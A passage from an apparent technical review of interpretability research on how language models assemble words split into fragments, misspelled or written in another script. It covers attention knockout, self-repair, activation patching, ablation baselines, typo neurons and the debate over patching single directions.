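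Attention from tokens after the word is not blocked, so the question mark can still attend to each of the six letters separately, and a later layer could combine them there. Because the recovery score is based on a search of the whole text, it would also count a word that the model assembles at the question mark. This could explain some of the remaining 0.18 for "Paris".

Geva and colleagues let the last position in GPT-2's prompt attend to only one token of a multi-token subject at a time. GPT-2 usually gave the same answer when that token was the subject's last, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when it was an earlier one. In ordinary text, the model seems to combine the tokens of a name at the last one. Running the same test on F-r-a-n-c-e would show whether the model combines the letters at the "e" or only later.

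Information can also leave a damaged word before a mask that starts in a late layer takes effect. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged part of a model's input and then copied hidden states from an undamaged run into single positions. Their main test model had ten layers and continued number sequences. In the first layer, repairing a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as changing an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, changing undamaged positions had more effect. Five pretrained language models showed the same pattern on questions with replaced or misspelled words, though the depth at which the switch occurred varied by task.

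If split words behave similarly, masking their letters in late layers will have little effect even when the model still needs the word, because the model will already have passed the information to other positions. The weak effect of late masks is therefore compatible with early assembly, but it does not show when assembly finishes.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a network can also compensate for an intervention. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they switched off one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. They first calculated the head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token. They then replaced that output with one from unrelated text and compared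 the loss with the direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means other components have restored three fifths of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the self-repair came from the last rescaling step, which divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else ends up larger. This repair requires no backup mechanism and can occur even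 after an intervention in the last layer.

Garg and Beck distinguish self-repair from a model's recovery from damaged input, but the two can occur together. They switched off up to all eight attention heads in one layer of their small model while it processed damaged sequences. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to normal. The heads in the other layers still worked, so this result doesn't show that attention plays no part in the recovery.

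Self-repair reduces the effect of a knockout, so it cannot explain the large drops that Yang and colleagues saw with early masks. It mainly makes small effects hard to interpret. A mask that covers all later layers limits the repair, since information cannot move between the letters again in those layers. But the feed-forward layers, the rescaling step and the positions after the word can still compensate.

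### Choosing the links to block as a control

To show that attention within words is special, a researcher should also block the same number of links elsewhere. The six letters of "France" have 15 links to earlier letters of the word, so a suitable control would block 15 links from these letters to the letters of "capital" in the same layers. If accuracy fell as much as before, the first result would be little evidence of word assembly. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

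Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, ran this kind of control on Laya, a small model that chooses among options with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often Laya followed the correct name instead of the correct description. In a version they had fine-tuned, blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in four middle layers lowered this rate from 67% to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. Blocking the marker's attention to the question, the other options or the text had no effect. They chose the layers using two groups of questions and confirmed the result on two others, where the rate fell from 75% to 19%.

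The links blocked as a control should match the links within a word in the amount of attention they carry, as well as in number. Attention is often stronger between nearby positions, so links to another word may carry less weight than links between letters of the same word. Blocking them may disturb the model less for that reason alone. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared the heads under study with two kinds of random heads. One kind came from the same layers, and the other also had similar attention to images. One group of heads had a larger effect than every control matched for both layer and attention, but at least one control matched only for layer had an equal or larger effect. The group's apparent importance therefore depended on which controls were used.

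Blocking a control link can also test whether the effect is specific to the original link. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks the link between a cultural item and its associated identity, then compares the effect with that of blocking the link to an unrelated identity. It also blocks the original link in random heads from the same layers. For the France question, one could block attention between the letters of "What" instead of those of "France". If the effect is specific to the country's name, the model should still answer "Paris".

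### Observed attention

Knockout takes more work than looking at which positions a head attends to. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes a head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B that attends from the last token of a four-token word to the earlier ones, most strongly to the first. The paper calls this a subjoiner head and infers that it helps build the word. The pattern makes this plausible, but attention weights do not show what the head transfers or whether later layers need it.

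An informal investigation of typing errors in Llama-3.2-1B similarly found a first-layer head that merged subwords, attending from later fragments of a misspelled word to earlier ones. The model normally explained "comptuer" as a computer, but with this head's output set to zero, it defined the word as "to be a part of something". Removing the head's output hardly affected text without typos. In a test that switched off each head in turn, only the loss of this one greatly weakened the model's preference for the corrected word over the misspelled one. All the words in that test had their first two letters swapped, so other errors may depend on other heads. Backup heads could also have hidden the importance of some components.

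A head that reacts to typos does not necessarily correct them. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish heads that repair typos from heads that typos disrupt. One of its "typo heads" in Gemma 2 9B tracks sentence boundaries. The same doubt applies to the form-sensitive heads found with scrambled words.

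Attention patterns also depend on which texts a researcher chooses. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by analyzing the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model. In GPT-2, the input at position $i$ is the sum of a token vector $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ therefore splits into six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^{\top} + b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}.$$

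Here $W$ and $b$ are fixed weights of the head, and $\sigma$ rescales each input. The first term gives the attraction between two tokens regardless of their positions. For the fragment "iens", head 7 scores "sap" and "Al" highest of all tokens in the vocabulary. These would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Ranking token pairs by this term identified frequent pairs in web text with an average AUC of 0.88. The AUC for head 1, which mostly attends to copies of the current token, was 0.40. The terms that depend only on position give higher scores to nearby tokens.

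Together, these preferences would direct attention to the neighboring fragments of a word. They would not be enough to find word boundaries in character-level text, because the nearest letter may belong to the previous word. Head 7 also links "Jackson" to "Peter" and "Michael", so it joins names as well as fragments. Kamoda and colleagues say they cannot explain how the model avoids merging tokens that are already whole words. Their analysis covers only one layer of an old model, and newer models encode position differently.

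Attention may identify the right layers but the wrong heads. In Laya, Khan and colleagues compared the amount of attention from markers to names with the effect of interventions. The two were strongly correlated across layers (0.73, where 1 is perfect) but almost uncorrelated across heads (0.01). No single head changed the results by more than 9 points, so picking the head with the most striking pattern would have revealed little.

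### Attention that predicts without causing

Observed attention can still help predict what a model will do. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with as many opening as closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. New strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested, showed which rule each model had learned.

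Some attention heads tracked where a string had closed more brackets than it had opened. Of the two- and three-layer models with a head that did this on familiar strings, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new ones. Such a head was present in 68% of the models that followed the rule. This attention pattern also somewhat predicted rule-following in models trained with held-out settings (AUC 0.73), while the settings themselves barely predicted it (AUC 0.54).

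Li and colleagues tested whether the pattern caused the behavior by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of tracking head, which always attended to the violations, then followed the nesting rule less often. Models with another type, which attended to violations only if the string ended in one, followed the rule more often. The second type had therefore hindered rule-following, even though having it predicted that a model would follow the rule. In a separate set of 79 models that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted rule-following, but removing it changed the results by less than one percentage point.

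Researchers had to switch off the head that merges subwords in Llama to rule out that it, too, was a by-product. But an intervention's effect on familiar inputs may not predict its effect on new ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers to new strings substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. An attention link that seems unnecessary when "France" is one token could therefore be essential when the word is split into six letters, so the knockout has to be run on the split word.

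## Swapping activations and switching off neurons

Blocking attention between the letters of a word can show that information has to pass between them, but not what the model does with that information afterwards. To find out, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another and check whether the result changes accordingly.

### How activation patching works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts about landmarks. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of, say, one feed-forward layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces that layer's output with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the layer's output carries information about the landmark. Switching the layer off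 would be a less specific test, because the answer might also get worse if the layer handled English grammar. Both prompts have the same grammar, so patching tests only the information that differs between them.

Copying an activation from a run that works into one that fails tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behavior, and copying the other way tests whether the behavior depends on it. The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". If the failing prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so the head looks irrelevant. If the failing prompt changes only "Nobel", restoring the head's output makes the circuit produce "Prize"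 again.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the gap closed:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{failing}}{\text{working} - \text{failing}}.$$

For example, if the failing run scores 0.44 and the working run 0.91, the gap is 0.47. A patched run that scores 0.69 has closed 0.25 of that gap, or 53%. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, calls this fraction faithfulness.

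### Measuring whether a split word has recovered

These three scores come from *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, in which Benzi Busigin and Yuval Pinter used patching to study split words. They collected 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B reads as one token and split them into fragments. The model received each word without any surrounding text, once whole and once split. Their measure of success, canonicity, compares the hidden states at the end of the word:

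$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h^{\text{split}}_{30},\, h^{\text{whole}}_{30}\big).$$

They compare at layer 30, the second-to-last of layers 0 to 31, because the last layer reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

Whether Llama 2 handles a split word correctly can depend on where the split falls. After "ad" + "vanced", it predicts words such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Likewise, after "show" + "n", it predicts "ights", as in "nights".

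To check whether canonicity tracks behavior in general, Busigin and Pinter ranked the two-fragment splits by canonicity. The model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time in the top fifth (average canonicity 0.97) and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth (average 0.65). The check is slightly circular because similarity also tracked next-token predictions best at layer 30, but neighboring late layers gave nearly the same result.

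The failing score of 0.44 is the average similarity between a badly recovered split word and a *different* whole word that shares one of its fragments. A canonicity of 0.48 is therefore hardly higher than the score for a wrong word.

Canonicity measures only how closely the model returns to its usual state. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model might represent the word in another form that later layers can use, which would score as a partial failure.

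### Separating attention from the feed-forward layer

Their main experiment uses pairs of split words that share one fragment. In each pair, the model recovers one word well and the other badly. The design changes one fragment at a time, as the Nobel example requires.

| Shared fragment | Recovered well | Recovered badly |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or ("poor"), 0.91 | err + or ("error"), 0.48 |
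| First | fo + lder ("folder"), 0.94 | fo + od ("food"), 0.51 |

"Poor" and "error" are split into "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", so the last position starts with the same embedding in both words. A feed-forward layer at that position therefore produces the same output for both until attention brings in information from "po" or "err".

"Folder" and "food" have the same "fo" at the first position and differ only in the fragment at the last position. That last fragment influences how much weight each attention head gives "fo", so the attention outputs could still differ between the two runs. Busigin and Pinter found that the layer 1 attention outputs within a pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.74 for words with different first fragments.

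The researchers used about 6,400 pairs of words that share the last fragment and 6,250 that share the first. In each pair, they copied one component's output at the last position from the well-recovered word into the badly recovered one, then measured how far the final state moved towards the well-recovered word. A successful patch makes the model process "err" + "or" as if it were "poor".

When the inputs shared their last fragment, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. The most effective feed-forward output, in layer 2, closed 28%. When the inputs shared their first fragment, the layer 1 attention output closed only 1%, while the layer 1 feed-forward output closed 53%. This suggests that attention brings information about the first fragment to the last position, where the feed-forward layer combines it with the fragment at that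 position.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results can depend on the measure, so it helps that Busigin and Pinter also measured next-token predictions. The attention patch raised agreement with the whole word's most likely next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, closing 42% of the gap to the 60.4% reached by well-recovered splits. Copying the same component from an unrelated word closed 1% of the gap.

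Attention in early layers also links separate words, so the effect might have little to do with assembling words from fragments. As a control, Busigin and Pinter patched 1,000 two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" in the same way. On a measure suited to both cases, this closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words, so the attention output matters far more for fragments than for neighboring words. They report no such control for the feed-forward layer, which probably needs one more than attention does, because Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that whole feed-forward layers make up most of the components that different tasks share. Switching off the components important for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than switching off those important for other tasks.

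### A weak signal from three heads

Most of the attention effect came from three of layer 1's 32 heads. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, but all three together closed 39%, well above the 24% expected from adding the two results. Testing one head at a time would therefore have underestimated their effect. Copying only the heads' attention patterns changed very little, so almost all of the effect came from the information they took from the first fragment.

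The heads' outputs only slightly resembled the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Still, words tended to recover better when the combined outputs pointed further in the direction of that embedding (a rank correlation of 0.52). Busigin and Pinter describe the heads' contribution as a nudge that depends on the first fragment, and say the feed-forward layer then uses this nudge to build the word.

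They tested how much the model depends on the feed-forward step by setting its output at the last position to zero in layer 1. Canonicity for the well-recovered words fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Doing the same in layer 0 caused a similar drop, and beyond layer 3 it had almost no effect. A score of 0.78 is still far above 0.44, so the other layers can do much of the recovery without layer 1's feed-forward step.

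### Lookup or gradual construction

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward layers retrieve a stored representation of the word. To test this, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 feed-forward output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, then declined. They argue that the layer cannot be retrieving discrete entries because there was no threshold or step.

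The smooth curve is weaker evidence than that, because a lookup could also produce it. Suppose the hidden state before the lookup is (1, 0), and the layer retrieves the stored vector (0, 2) and adds it to get (1, 2). Multiplying the retrieved vector by $\alpha$ gives (1, 2$\alpha$) instead. The cosine similarity between this state and (1, 2) is 0.45 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.95 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.94 at $\alpha = 4$. This curve also rises smoothly and then falls, even though the layer retrieved one fixed entry.

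The experiment changes the layer's output, but the all-or-nothing step in a lookup would occur inside the layer, before that output. A better test would scale the attention signal entering the layer and look for a sudden change in the output. It would measure each word separately, because averaging over words whose steps occur at different strengths would produce a smooth curve. The published curve is still evidence against a later layer accepting or rejecting the word at a fixed threshold.

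The two accounts also differ less than they appear to. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon in which a word's form combines several vectors and may come from more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter's evidence fits that description and mainly contradicts a stricter version in which each word has a single entry.

### Longer words

The same method can show how many layers a model needs to process a word. Busigin and Pinter took words that differed only in their first fragment and copied the whole hidden state at the last position from one to another, one layer at a time. For two-fragment words, copying the state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap. Three-fragment words needed layer 5, but six-fragment words needed only layer 6. When three-fragment words differed in the middle instead of at the start, layer 3 was enough, so the distance from the differing fragment to the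 end of the word also matters.

The middle fragments pass some of the information along. To measure this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the direction, copying hidden states at the middle positions from a badly recovered word into a well-recovered one. These fragments were identical in both words, so any damage had to come from what their positions had picked up from the first fragment. In words with five fragments, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the position before it.

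Corrupting all the middle positions together in one layer lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In the five-fragment words, this was about 1.6 times the sum of the effects of corrupting each position separately, so the positions can partly compensate for one another. Even the joint effect was modest, which suggests that much of the information passes directly to the end of the word.

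F-r-a-n-c-e also has six tokens, so these figures suggest that Llama 2 could assemble most of it by about layer 6. But Busigin and Pinter did not report separately on words split entirely into letters, and a single letter is less useful for identifying a word than a longer fragment because it appears in thousands of words.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter found the two-stage pattern in all twelve models they tested, which come from eight families and have 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. The number of layers varied widely. For seven of the models, the table shows the first layer at which the hidden state closed 80% of the gap.

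| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

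Position encoding represents the order of a model's tokens. Learned absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the embedding of the token there, so an attention head has to compute from two such vectors that one token directly precedes another. Rotary encoding and ALiBi make the distance between two tokens available in the attention calculation itself. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this lets a head pick out the preceding fragment in one step, but they have not tested this.

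All six models with rotary encoding were faster than all five with learned encoding on words of three and four fragments, and none of the other features examined separated the two groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo make a fairly close comparison because they share a tokenizer and training corpus. But eleven models are too few to rule out every other difference, and the models with learned encoding all belong to older families. Training two copies of one model with different encodings would test the effect of encoding properly.

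These results also qualify the analysis by Kamoda and colleagues, who found preferences in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer that would join fragments. In the two larger GPT-2 models, copying the hidden state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. The preferences may start the joining, but very little of it seems complete that early.

### Why patching and decoding point to different layers

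Patching suggests that by layer 2, Llama2-7B has largely resolved a word split into two fragments. Yet when Kaplan and colleagues decoded split words in the same model with the input-embedding lens, success peaked near layer 15. In their Patchscopes test on naturally split words, it peaked at layers 5 to 7.

A lens succeeds only when the hidden state is already closest to the word's embedding, whereas a patch at layer 2 succeeds if the state contains enough information for the next 28 layers to complete the computation, because canonicity is not measured until layer 30. A state could contain all the information needed to produce "poor" without resembling the embedding of "poor". The similarity of 0.053 between the heads' outputs and that embedding fits this explanation. Patchscopes also lets the model process the state further, so it should succeed earlier than the lens, and it does.

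Differences in the inputs may explain part of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues used words split into up to five fragments, usually with context, while the layer 2 figure is for isolated words split into two. Longer words explain a delay to about layer 6 at most, so they can't account for the whole gap.

Researchers could connect the two results by applying the lens to a patched run. If they copied the layer 2 state from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" and the lens then returned "poor" around layer 15, they would know that the early signal leads to the word the lens finds later. Until someone runs this test, one could reasonably say that a model assembles a word in its early layers, where the outcome is largely fixed, or in its middle layers, where the lens can first read the word.

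### Predicting the outcome early

If the outcome is largely fixed by layer 2, a probe there should predict it. To build one, Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average layer 2 hidden state of the 20% of splits with the lowest canonicity from that of the 20% with the highest. They scored new words by how far their hidden states pointed along this direction. The AUC was 0.94 for isolated words. For words in Wikipedia sentences, it was 0.97 with a probe fitted on such sentences and 0.91 with the probe fitted on isolated words. Shuffling the labels reduced performance to chance.

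Leaving out the middle three fifths of the splits makes the task easier, so these scores would probably be lower for an ordinary mix of words. Many of the published failures also end in a single letter, as "advance" + "d" and "show" + "n" do, so the probe could learn which endings lead to failures without detecting anything about the assembly. Its performance improved over the first layers, which suggests that it uses more than the last fragment. Comparing it with a classifier given only the fragments would show how much more it uses.

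A probe like this might detect, before a model starts to answer, that the model has misread a word. However, the method needs a whole-word token for comparison, so it covers only words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. Rare names and technical terms, where detection would be most useful, have no such token. Busigin and Pinter say it is not yet known whether the same mechanism handles these words.

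### What to put in place of a component

Switching a component off also requires a replacement value, because later layers use the component's output as input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average value over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses its value on another text.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) divides an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on ordinary text and rises to 2.5 at a typo. Mean ablation would set it back to 2.0, removing only the response to the typo. Zero ablation would also remove the constant 2.0, which later layers may rely on for every sentence.

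The choice between setting units to zero and setting them to their average activation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off sets of units both ways and compared the drops in performance. The correlation between the drops was at least 0.988 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activations were close to zero. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero.

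Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the component's information. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value misleads later layers, for instance by resembling a different input or by clashing with the rest of the hidden state. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant $a^*$ that leaves the model's predictions as close as possible to normal:

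$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big].$$

Here $M(x; a)$ is the model's output when the component always has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the usual one. No constant carries information about the input, so any damage that zero or the mean does beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. In a test on GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33.0% as much as the mean. So most of the damage from zero ablation in that test did not come from lost information. The task involved recognizing names in short sentences, so the percentages may differ for split words.

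### Neurons that respond to typing errors

Zero ablation is the main test in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, by Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, as in "a youneg swan".

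A typing error usually also changes the number of tokens. "Young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". A neuron that reacts to "youneg" might therefore be reacting to the split and not to the wrong letter. To separate the two, Tsuji and colleagues made a third version of each definition with correct spelling but the same number of tokens, such as "y" + "oung". They scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by

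$$\Delta = s_{\text{typo}} - \max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s_{\text{split}}),$$

where $s$ is its average activation at the important words and just before the answer. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.7 on split words scores 0.2. Without the split words it would have scored 0.7, mostly for a reaction to the split. They called the top 0.5% typo neurons.

These neurons were common in the middle layers of all models. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also had many in their late layers.

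Switching off the neurons thought to repair typos in Gemma 2 2B reduced accuracy on text with typos from 0.86 to 0.73, but it reduced accuracy on clean text more, from 1.00 to 0.84. If the neurons only repaired typos, accuracy on clean text should not have fallen. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons also help with general grammar or word structure. These results give no evidence that the neurons in Gemma 2 2B specialize in typos.

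The two drops are not quite comparable, because the clean set contains only questions the model gets right, so its accuracy can only fall. Tsuji and colleagues also switched off random neurons as a control, which gives a fairer baseline. The table shows how many more points each model lost without its typo neurons than without the same number of random ones.

| Model | Extra loss on clean text | Extra loss on typos |
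|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6 | 11 |

Only three Qwen models lost clearly more performance on inputs with typos. Even for these models the evidence is weak, because Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, with a single random set of neurons.

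Some of the damage to clean text may come from setting the neurons to zero. Neurons chosen for large differences in activation tend to have large activations in general, so zeroing them removes more than zeroing random neurons. Setting each typo neuron to its average activation on clean text would remove the extra response to errors and leave ordinary processing mostly intact. If accuracy then fell only on text with typos, that would be stronger evidence that these neurons are specific to typos.

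Sets of neurons can be specific to a task. Li and Subramani found that switching off the neurons important for one task lowered performance on that task by about 29 points more than switching off those important for other tasks. They selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Tsuji and colleagues instead selected them by activation, which can pick out neurons that respond strongly to typos without helping the model handle them.

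Tsuji and colleagues also compared typos that the models handled correctly with typos that led to wrong answers. When Gemma 2 models answered correctly, more of the typo neurons were in the layers between about 20% and 40% of the model's depth. When the 9B and 27B models failed, more were in the early layers. The early neurons may therefore signal a problem more often than they fix it. This comparison is a better guide to which neurons help than the overall ranking, but it used only 100 examples of each kind and did not intervene on the neurons.

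### Typo heads and the role of context

Tsuji and colleagues measured how evenly each attention head spread its attention, and looked for the heads where typos changed this most. Most of these heads spread their attention more evenly when the text contained typos. The researchers infer that these heads draw on the wider context to correct the error. But a head might also spread its attention because the typo has removed the token it normally attends to.

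Switching off the typo heads didn't show whether they matter specifically for typos. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on typos fell from 0.95 to 0.67 without the typo heads and to 0.33 without the same number of random heads. On clean text, accuracy was 0.69 without the typo heads and 0.35 without the random ones. One random set is a poor baseline because it can easily include a head that the model needs for everything. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell to about 0.1 with either set switched off, which is too low to show which heads matter for typos.

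Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the core of typo correction happens in the middle layers and uses the global context. Wei and colleagues studied scrambled words and reached nearly the opposite view. In their experiments, removing the surrounding text barely changed how similar the scrambled word's hidden state was to that of the original word.

Neither study settles the role of context. Tsuji and colleagues never varied the context, relying instead on where the neurons are and on earlier work, including *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, that links the middle layers to wider context. Wei and colleagues did vary it, but only with long words, which can usually be recognized from their form alone. Short, ambiguous typos would be a better test. For example, "frm" suggests "farm" in "The cows are back on the frm" and "form" in "Please sign the frm". A researcher could copy the hidden states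 at "cows" into the other sentence, layer by layer, and see when the model's reading of "frm" changes. This would test the role of context directly, though the sentences would need the same number of tokens before the typo.

### An illusion in patching single directions

Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole output of a component. Researchers who want to find a single concept often patch only one direction within an activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, they replace the target's component along $v$ with the source's:

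$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching activations along a direction can succeed even if the model never uses that direction to represent the concept. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and returns the third plus twice the second. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0, so only the third carries $x$ to the output.

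Patching the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch carried the difference between the runs from the first value into the second, a pathway that the network never normally uses, so it only appears to have found where the network stores $x$.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which two people go to a store and one hands something to the other. If John hands something to Mary, the model completes the sentence with "Mary". The researchers trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to change which name the model prefers. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores, by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the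 part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the correct preference. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% after the same kind of removal. Patching the entire residual stream reduced it by 123.6%, so that direction passed the same checks.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the results are facts about the geometry of distributed representations, and that the proposed check can wrongly reject a good explanation. In the toy network, the third value is plainly the right one to patch, but removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output means the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

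That figure depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. Stretching it back to length 1 makes the patch give 5 again, but the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't separate good from bad directions in this network, with or without this stretching.

Their other objections concern GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. A change in scores can also look large even when the answer stays the same. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the preference, but the model gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the scores by half is important even if it can't change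 the answer alone.

The strongest evidence for the illusion in GPT-2 comes from patching the entire layer. If the layer normally passed on information about which name came first, replacing its full activation should have moved the answer in the same direction as the partial patch. It didn't, so the partial patch created an effect that the layer doesn't normally have. Liu and Chen note that researchers still disagree about how often this happens.

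The experiments on split words largely avoid the problem, because the model itself produced each copied output. An output can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the hidden state, or when it is multiplied by 4. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments in other work that multiply a feature by up to 15.

The risk is greater for more targeted tests, such as exchanging only the directions for "France" and "Italy" at the end of a split or enciphered word. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer for this than the inside of a feed-forward layer, because everything the model has computed at that position passes through it. A simple check is to copy the whole hidden state from a run with "Italy" to the same position. If that also changes the answer to "Rome", the model does pass on information about the country from that position. If only exchanging the directions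 changes the answer, the experiment has probably activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

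## The same language in another script

Some languages have more than one writing system. Hindi speakers normally write "flower" as फूल, in the Devanagari script, but online many type "phool". Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and can write "France" as either Француска or Francuska. Switching scripts replaces nearly all the tokens but keeps the language and the meaning, so it is a good test of whether a model converts different inputs into one internal form. Researchers have studied this question with the logit lens, probes, patching and sparse autoencoders, and in 2026 two groups reached nearly opposite answers.

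A model has to read the script of the prompt and choose a script for its reply. It could convert two scripts for the same language to a common form when reading and still use separate mechanisms to write them, so evidence about how a model writes the scripts is weak evidence about how it reads them.

### Latin letters in the late layers

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens, which decodes hidden states with the output matrix, on models translating single words. When Llama-2-7B translated the French word "porte" (door) into Hindi, the lens decoded pieces of "darwaza", the Hindi word in Latin letters, from layers 20 to 29 before the Devanagari form appeared. The researchers named this effect latent romanization, after the term for writing a language in Latin letters.

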